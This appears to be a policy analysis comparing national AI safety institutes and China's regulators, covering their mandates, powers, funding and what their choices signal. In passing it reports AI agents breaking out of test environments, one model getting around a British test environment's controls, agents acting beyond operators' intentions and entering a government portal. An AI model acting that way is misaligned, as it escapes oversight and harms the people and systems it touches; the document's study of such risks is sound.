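Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must assess its safety, and many must also register with the CAC. Singer and colleagues find that the assessments focus mainly on keeping out politically sensitive content. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects could pass and still help someone plan an attack on a water company. Registration therefore offers little protection against catastrophic risk, but it does give China a compulsory check before the public can use a service, which Britain and the United States lack.

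The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. It covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. It also appears to test whether a model asks for rights of its own. That test is somewhat relevant to loss of control, but a model can ask for rights without being able to escape from a server, and a dangerous agent may never ask for them.

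Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed experts to regularly test safeguards and check for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A researcher at a state institute that helped write the framework described a better system, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The White House accord promises self-assessment and outside verification but gives no regulator the right to make spot checks.

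### An association instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its public debut in February 2025 at an event beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a research network. That is a better description, because it links existing organisations:

- Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose address and telephone number it uses
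- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two research centres with government backing
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

The association's leading figures have influence outside it. They include Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award and has warned that AI could eliminate humanity, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, appears closely connected to the association and has promoted it in public.

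Fu wrote that the association was "established with government support", but nobody has publicly said which ministry provided it. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been the planning commission. In June 2025 they found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. France's INESIA is also a network, but two named parts of the French government steer it. If a Chinese model helped someone make a pathogen, it would be hard to say which official should have made the association act.

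The association's main role is to represent China abroad. Its launch document proposed early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and limits on the spread of dangerous models. It can also advise the Chinese government. It does not test models, but several of its members do, including the Beijing academy, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, though Singer and colleagues consider the quality of some of this work unclear.

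A network let the Chinese government avoid choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that were competing to become the national institute. It also kept existing experts in place, as in France. But the association's members answer to different institutions and may use different tests, whereas AISI is a single body that reports to ministers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", so it does not meet the goal the party set in 2024.

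### What 2026 added

A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January with a clause on AI, but it gave developers no new duties. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. This risk is more practical to address than the power-seeking machines in the framework's warnings, because an engineer can test whether a user can stop an agent.

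Rules on AI companions followed the older pattern. They require a security assessment when a service launches, changes substantially, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the University of Cologne. The user thresholds suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as emotional dependence, but would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a single user may be enough to misuse a model to make a weapon.

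Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a major standards body has also proposed eight new standards for agents, in a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats. A general AI law is less certain. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader legislation. Academics have written several drafts, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* had earlier concluded that policymakers preferred small, targeted rules and did not see a single law as urgent.

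Independent testing had mixed results. Concordia AI runs its own platform for monitoring frontier models, and its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved by May while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI's risk measures rose severalfold in August. That month, AISI found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the controls of a British test environment.

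The Chinese and American governments also discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders' meeting in Washington on 24 September launched a formal dialogue. The two governments reached no binding agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they would discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents. Such a system could be valuable even between rivals, since an AI agent's mistaken attack on a foreign power grid might look like an act of war. It would work only if companies told their own governments about incidents quickly.

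China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the 2026 framework names as a platform for international work. Burnham's plan for a G20 compact will therefore compete for Chinese attention with an organisation that China proposed.

### Serious concern or diplomacy?

Public warnings from Chinese leaders are the weakest evidence of serious concern. Premier Li Qiang spoke in June 2026 of humanity "losing control", according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), and in July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Both spoke at international conferences, where such statements also support China's claim to lead on AI governance. MIRI, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, collects many similar remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but some come from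 scientists such as Zeng Yi, who do not decide policy.

Texts for a domestic audience are better evidence of the government's own views. The Politburo discussed AI risks, and the CAC has supported three frameworks that Chinese companies are supposed to use. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. China Daily (2025) reports that a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the association's members, wrote on the CAC's website that the 2025 framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. The government would have had little reason to publish that in Chinese for its own industry if it were interested only in foreign opinion.

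Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank published the ranking before the summer of 2026, when agents broke out of several companies' tests, so officials may now judge the likelihood differently. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Some of the concern is about American models. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure.

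The evidence that the association mainly serves diplomacy is stronger. It launched in Paris, its website was only in English, and it had no visible staff to do testing in China. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supported it mostly to take part in international discussions, though they think the experts' own concern is genuine. Those experts could still gain influence in China through their international role, but the association's activities are a poor measure of how seriously the Chinese state takes the risk.

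The CAC's registration tests are a better measure. If the regulator required frontier models to pass tests on biology, hacking and control before release, Chinese developers would have to spend money or delay a product because of catastrophic risk. The CAC already has the authority and the contact with companies, so adding these tests should be easier than creating a new regulator. The 2026 framework acknowledges that developers cannot repair every copy of an open-weight model, so those models would have to pass the tests before their weights are published.

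## What the institutions have in common, where they differ and what they signal

Governments have given these bodies similar names but very different resources. The table compares the main ones on seven questions, using the latest figures. A question mark means there is no clear public answer. The table omits advisory councils because none of them tests models.

| Body | Mandate | Home | Legal basis | Access to models | After a bad result | Money and staff | Publishes |
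|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Severe risks, with a focus on security | Probably the Cabinet Office | Ministers' decision | Voluntary agreements | Can warn developer, ministers and public | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Yes, including results for named models |
| US: CAISSI | "Demonstrable" risks, standards, help for American industry | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision | Voluntary agreements | Can inform developer and officials | Up to $10 million a year; under a third of AISI's staff | Guidance; no new results for American models since June 2026 |
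| US: NSA scheme | Hacking ability of frontier models | Department of War | Executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | ? | ? | No |
| EU: AI Office | Enforce the AI Act and promote uptake | European Commission | Statute | Legal right | Can order changes or withdrawal, and fine | 145 staff, 38 of them in the safety team; budget ? | ? |
| France: INESIA | Evaluation and security | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision | Voluntary | Can advise | ? | Guidance |
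| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Risks in models and harms from their use | Industry department | Government decision | Voluntary | Can advise regulators | A$29.9 million, period ?; staff ? | ? |
| Canada: institute | Research and testing | Innovation ministry, with two research bodies | Government decision | Voluntary | Can advise | C$50 million over five years; staff ? | Guidance |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Guides, tools and evaluation | IPA, serving 12 ministries | Government decision | Voluntary | Can report to ministries | About 30 staff in March 2026; budget ? | Guides and a testing tool |
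| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Research and testing | State research centre under the science ministry | Government decision | Voluntary | Can advise the ministry | ? | Little |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Research and checks on technical claims | IndiaAI Mission | Government decision | ? | Can advise | ? | ? |
| China: CAC | Online services, mainly their political content | State internet regulator | Regulations | Compulsory assessment | Can keep a service from the public | ? | Risk frameworks |
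| China: association | Link laboratories and represent China abroad | ? | ? | None of its own | Can advise | No staff or budget visible in June 2025 | Position papers |

### Whose permission the testers need

Most of these bodies can see a model before its release only if the developer agrees. The developer's own government can also affect access, as it did for Britain in autumn 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A British law on access would help if a company were reluctant, but in a dispute like this one the company would have to disobey one of the two governments.

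### Where expertise and power are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It covers 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU and every country in the table except the United States and China, and records what each one's laws, guidance and strategies require and of whom. Eleven of the 20 have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

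Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety let organisations assess themselves. Six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's. The abstract mentions only the EU, but the count in the text includes both. Most provisions name a kind of test but don't set a failing score. Only two, one British and one European, address how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the main question in biosecurity. Four address whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those come from a framework the Australian state of New South Wales has for its own agencies.

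The study also lists 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. About half have enforcement powers, but most of these are older regulators in fields such as banking or data protection. Of the 31 bodies that governments created for AI, only four have such powers, and one has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. A bank regulator can punish a bank for careless use of a model but probably cannot test the model, while AISI can test models but cannot punish banks. Sharing findings would help the regulator supervise banks, but neither body has authority over the model's developer.

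Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their method can understate a government's influence because it relies on written rules. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may get more compliance than its laws suggest. American developers are less likely to read government guidance that way.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group, scored public information on 24 countries against 22 indicators. Most countries did relatively well at setting up institutions and worse at technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how the world judges AI governance, and the writers expressly refuse to rank countries.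 But their main finding does not favour any country, and it agrees with that of Schwab and colleagues, who used a different method.

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together. None of the three has gained regulatory powers since, but their purposes have diverged. The American office must now oppose foreign rules as well as test models, and Japan plans to connect its institute's findings to binding orders.

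*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) objects instead that the institutes ignore harm people already suffer. It gives them an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, and concludes, "The institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present." This is too sweeping, since India's programme pays for deepfake detectors and Australia's institute advises regulators on everyday harms. The average also hides that AISI has several times as much money as most of the others. The criticism is stronger for countries outside the group, which have to live with imported systems that nobody has tested in their languages.

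### Publication

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News uses car safety as an example of open government testing. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, studies the damage, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. No body in the table does all of this for frontier AI. AISI tests and publishes but cannot set a binding standard, and the AI Office can enforce rules but has become known for its requests to companies rather than for test results. The comparison is limited because AI test results, unlike crash reports, could help someone build a weapon.

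### Warnings, institutes and incidents

All nine jurisdictions signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, thereby accepting that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their institutes the same month. The others followed over the next two years, and all had a body in place before the breaches of summer 2026. Governments therefore usually acknowledged the risk before they set up an institute, and set up the institute before any major incident.

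Governments could sign the Bletchley Declaration without changing anything at home, and national policy often lagged behind it. Japan and Australia both signed, but Japan's 2025 AI law does not mention catastrophic risk and Australia's 2025 plan says little about it.

The EU and South Korea passed binding duties into law before the breaches, as part of much wider AI laws. Australia promised a law for frontier developers only after an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal. Japan began reviewing its law after Mythos launched, then added systems that escape control to the plan after the breaches.

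Britain had both early warnings and an incident of its own. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that agents had acted beyond what their operators intended, including in AISI's own tests. He also reported AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase each year. Ministers had this finding from May, before the breaches, but neither the finding nor the breaches have led to a bill on frontier developers. Britain's experience shows that an incident is not always enough, although one in Australia achieved in weeks what years of expert advice had not.

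### Why some choices are better evidence than others

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why an employer might trust a degree more than an applicant's word. Anyone can claim to be capable, but a degree takes less effort for a capable student than for a weak one. The same reasoning applies to governments. A speech on catastrophic risk takes a minister almost no effort, so ministers can give one whether or not they care about the risk.

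A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government gives severe risk high priority. Suppose also that 90% of such governments would give a speech about it, but so would 75% of the others. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the government is serious ÷ chance if it is not)

The speech multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, so the chance rises from 50% to only about 55%. If 40% of serious governments would give a regulator power over developers, compared with 5% of the others, such a law multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the chance from 50% to 89%. The absence of a law is much weaker evidence, because many serious governments would not have passed one either. It multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and lowers the chance to 39%. Canada's lapsed bill therefore does not show that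 its ministers did not care.

A government's spending on these institutions is evidence of how seriously it takes frontier AI risk, because ministers could have spent the money on something more popular. The amount alone is not enough, since a government may fund testing to build an industry. The share of an AI package that goes to safety also depends on what else the package includes. In Canada's C$2.4 billion package, for example, spending on computers far exceeded everything else. Funding that a government renews each year is better evidence than one large announcement.

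**Legal powers** are harder to reverse than a minister's decision, and they upset companies that a government may want to attract. But a government risks little by holding a power it doesn't use. South Korea's fines are in law but not yet in force, so they are weaker evidence than the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

**Independence** means that a government gives up control over what its experts may find. Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) compared regulators in Western Europe and found that governments gave more independence to those in economic fields, where they had to convince investors that the rules would last. No investor needs such a promise about catastrophic risk, which may be one reason none of the testing institutes is independent of ministers. The American office shows the risk of this dependence,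 since it lost a director within days and then lost permission to publish its reviews.

Publication is informative when the finding hurts the government or its friends, because a government interested only in good news would not release it. Two examples are AISI's report on its own agents' unauthorised actions and its letter to Burnham. He read parts of the letter to MPs the day after it arrived, according to the transcript by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

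Routine documents are useful too, because ministers write them with less thought for headlines. The last annual report of DSIT (2026), published in July, lists ten principal risks to the department, including the failure of a university and disruption to online services, but not loss of control or an AI-enabled weapon. AISI's work appears under the goal of "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who come across harmful content online, while the growth goal has six indicators. These omissions don't prove neglect, because such a register covers threats to a department's own plans, and the department still employed AISI's staff. But managers tend to work towards what they measure, and none of the indicators measured whether Britain had become safer from frontier AI.

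### Testing what a name predicts

Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025. The two institutes did not change in similar ways, so the names are not good predictors of how they changed.

Who could stop a publication would have been a better predictor of what both institutions did than their names. After being renamed, AISI kept studying loss of control and publishing, and it is due to receive another £120 million. The American office also kept testing and publishing for a year after its renaming, then had to stop its reviews, though its name hadn't changed. Its third name contains "super intelligence", which sounds like a much more ambitious subject, but the office's mandate hardly changed.

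The names were a little informative about subjects at the edge of the mandate. When AISI changed its name, it also dropped bias from its remit. In the ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, Kyle said that his department handled bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supports people who build tools against discrimination but does not test frontier models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change also left people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge it. Two cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that a new name may help predict which subjects a body will drop, though it is a poor guide to how well the body will do its remaining work.

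### Four explanations for an institute

A government might create an institute to prepare for regulation, to avoid it, to gain access to foreign developers, or to help its industry and diplomats. These motives can coexist, and ministers rarely admit to more than one. Each motive would lead us to expect different things, so some evidence can count against it.

One view is that these institutions prepare for regulation, with officials learning to test models first and writing rules later. Schwab and colleagues find that Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Nigeria and the EU all build capacity before introducing most duties. In March 2025, when asked about giving AISI regulatory powers, the British minister Feryal Clark said the government was clear in its ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. Seven months later, when asked whether AISI would gain binding functions, Baroness Lloyd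 said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament records.

The explanation becomes weaker each year that a government has test results but introduces no bill. Britain has had such results for almost three years. The explanation fits Japan better, because the July plan links the institute's findings to rules and officials have outlined a law. The EU did much of this in the opposite order, adopting the duties before it had enough staff to check compliance.

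**Avoiding regulation.** Australia looked like a clear case of using an institute to avoid regulation in December 2025, when ministers dropped their mandatory guardrails and funded one. If they meant the institute as a substitute, it failed within a year, because the government then promised a law. Canada fits this explanation poorly because ministers launched its institute while their AI bill was still before Parliament, so they could not have meant the institute to replace that law. The best evidence for this explanation would be a minister citing an institute's work as the reason companies needed no new duties. A bill that gave the institute's findings legal force would be strong evidence against it.

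A country may set up an institute to gain access to frontier models. If it has no frontier developers of its own, it has little to offer them, but skilled testers who find flaws for free are useful to them. By July 2026 AISI had agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT, and enough technical staff to make use of them. This motive cannot explain the American office, whose main developers are at home and whose latest published results concern Chinese models that anyone can download. It would also be a weaker explanation for Britain if a country without an institute obtained the same early access. The 17-day interruption shows how little control Britain has over the access it gained, though it does not disprove the motive.

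The strongest evidence of institutions helping industry and diplomacy comes from the United States. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium formed around its safety institute. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the group would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and that its work includes promoting American AI technology. NIST also said that its testing office would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in talks with other institutes.

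Britain also has an industrial interest. Ministers calculated that British firms that check AI systems could together be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help these firms grow. AISI would then support companies whose competence it might have to judge.

If AISI served industry, we would expect it to avoid findings that hurt industry. It has reported breaking the safeguards of every system it tested, which is evidence against this explanation. However, most of those systems come from American companies, so the finding was less damaging to British industry than to American industry. A stronger test would be whether AISI publishes a damaging report on a British developer.

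Critics of these offices sometimes use the word "capture" too loosely. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof, under which a critic should show both that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. The halt to American publications arguably meets the first part of this standard, but evidence for the second is missing so far. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. Simple capture would not predict that a company would want a stronger tester, though OpenAI may prefer a friendly federal office to 50 state regulators.

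### The international network

The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they formed in November 2024. By July 2026 it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and China are not members. Before the network's first meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warned that cooperation would take staff time and perhaps money. It also asked members to set clear goals, which is good advice for a small institute like Japan's.

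In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), the members described the change as a "re-focus" on their long-term priorities and made Britain the coordinator. Schwab and colleagues report that Canada has since given its own institute a similar name. An American administration that dislikes talk of safety can more easily accept a name about measurement, though no member has given that as the reason.

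The network has run joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same systems and compare their methods. A July 2025 exercise covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information and how to test them for cybersecurity. When two institutes get different scores from the same model, a joint test lets them trace the cause, which is hard for a developer to do from two separate reports.

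Members turned this experience into shared guidance. They released their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July. According to AISI, it tells outside evaluators how to choose a test's purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper records. Singapore's institute wrote separately about testing a whole system instead of the model alone. A harmless model might become dangerous, for example, once a company connects it to a payment system. The network plans to cover agents next, which is overdue because agents under test carried out break-ins over the summer.

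The American office hosted the network's San Diego meeting, was still a member in July 2026 and tested Kimi K3 with AISI that month. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordination "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing, but that is too strong a description of the whole relationship. Still, the network has no power over its members and could not have made the White House restore AISI's access in September. Shared methods also do not settle how dangerous a model has to be before somebody stops its release.

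Members also have to decide how much to tell one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) weighed the benefits and risks of passing on what the two best-informed institutes knew. A small institute would learn most from the details of a successful attack, but these would also do the most harm if they leaked. Tools and general findings are safer to share, and they make up most of what the network has published so far.

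Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that real global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. The summer's breaches crossed borders but did limited damage. If a worse breach occurs, people in the network will at least know each other and use some of the same software.

### Shared scientific advice

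A government without a strong institute can still read the *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing these countries have to a shared source of scientific advice. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* wrongly calls it the network's first report; the Bletchley summit commissioned it a year before the network existed. Staff at AISI and Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, ran the secretariat for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu and Australia's temporary expert group.

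Shared advice saves each country from repeating the same review, and a minister in Canberra or Delhi can use it to question a company's claims. Experts from rival countries and companies examine the text, so a government cannot easily dismiss it as another's propaganda. The tradeoff is that it does not recommend policy. An annual report also goes out of date quickly, so shorter updates now come out between editions.

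It now has competition. A United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The same month, according to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN panel may reach governments that had little part in the Bletchley process, but if the bodies disagree about a risk, ministers will be able to pick the advice they prefer.

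The greater difficulty is access to evidence. Bengio's team reviews research that scientists can read and check, so it cannot draw on classified American tests or much of what companies know about their internal systems. AISI's staff may know of results that they cannot put into a public review. If governments do more of their testing in secret, less of the evidence will reach the countries that depend most on shared advice.
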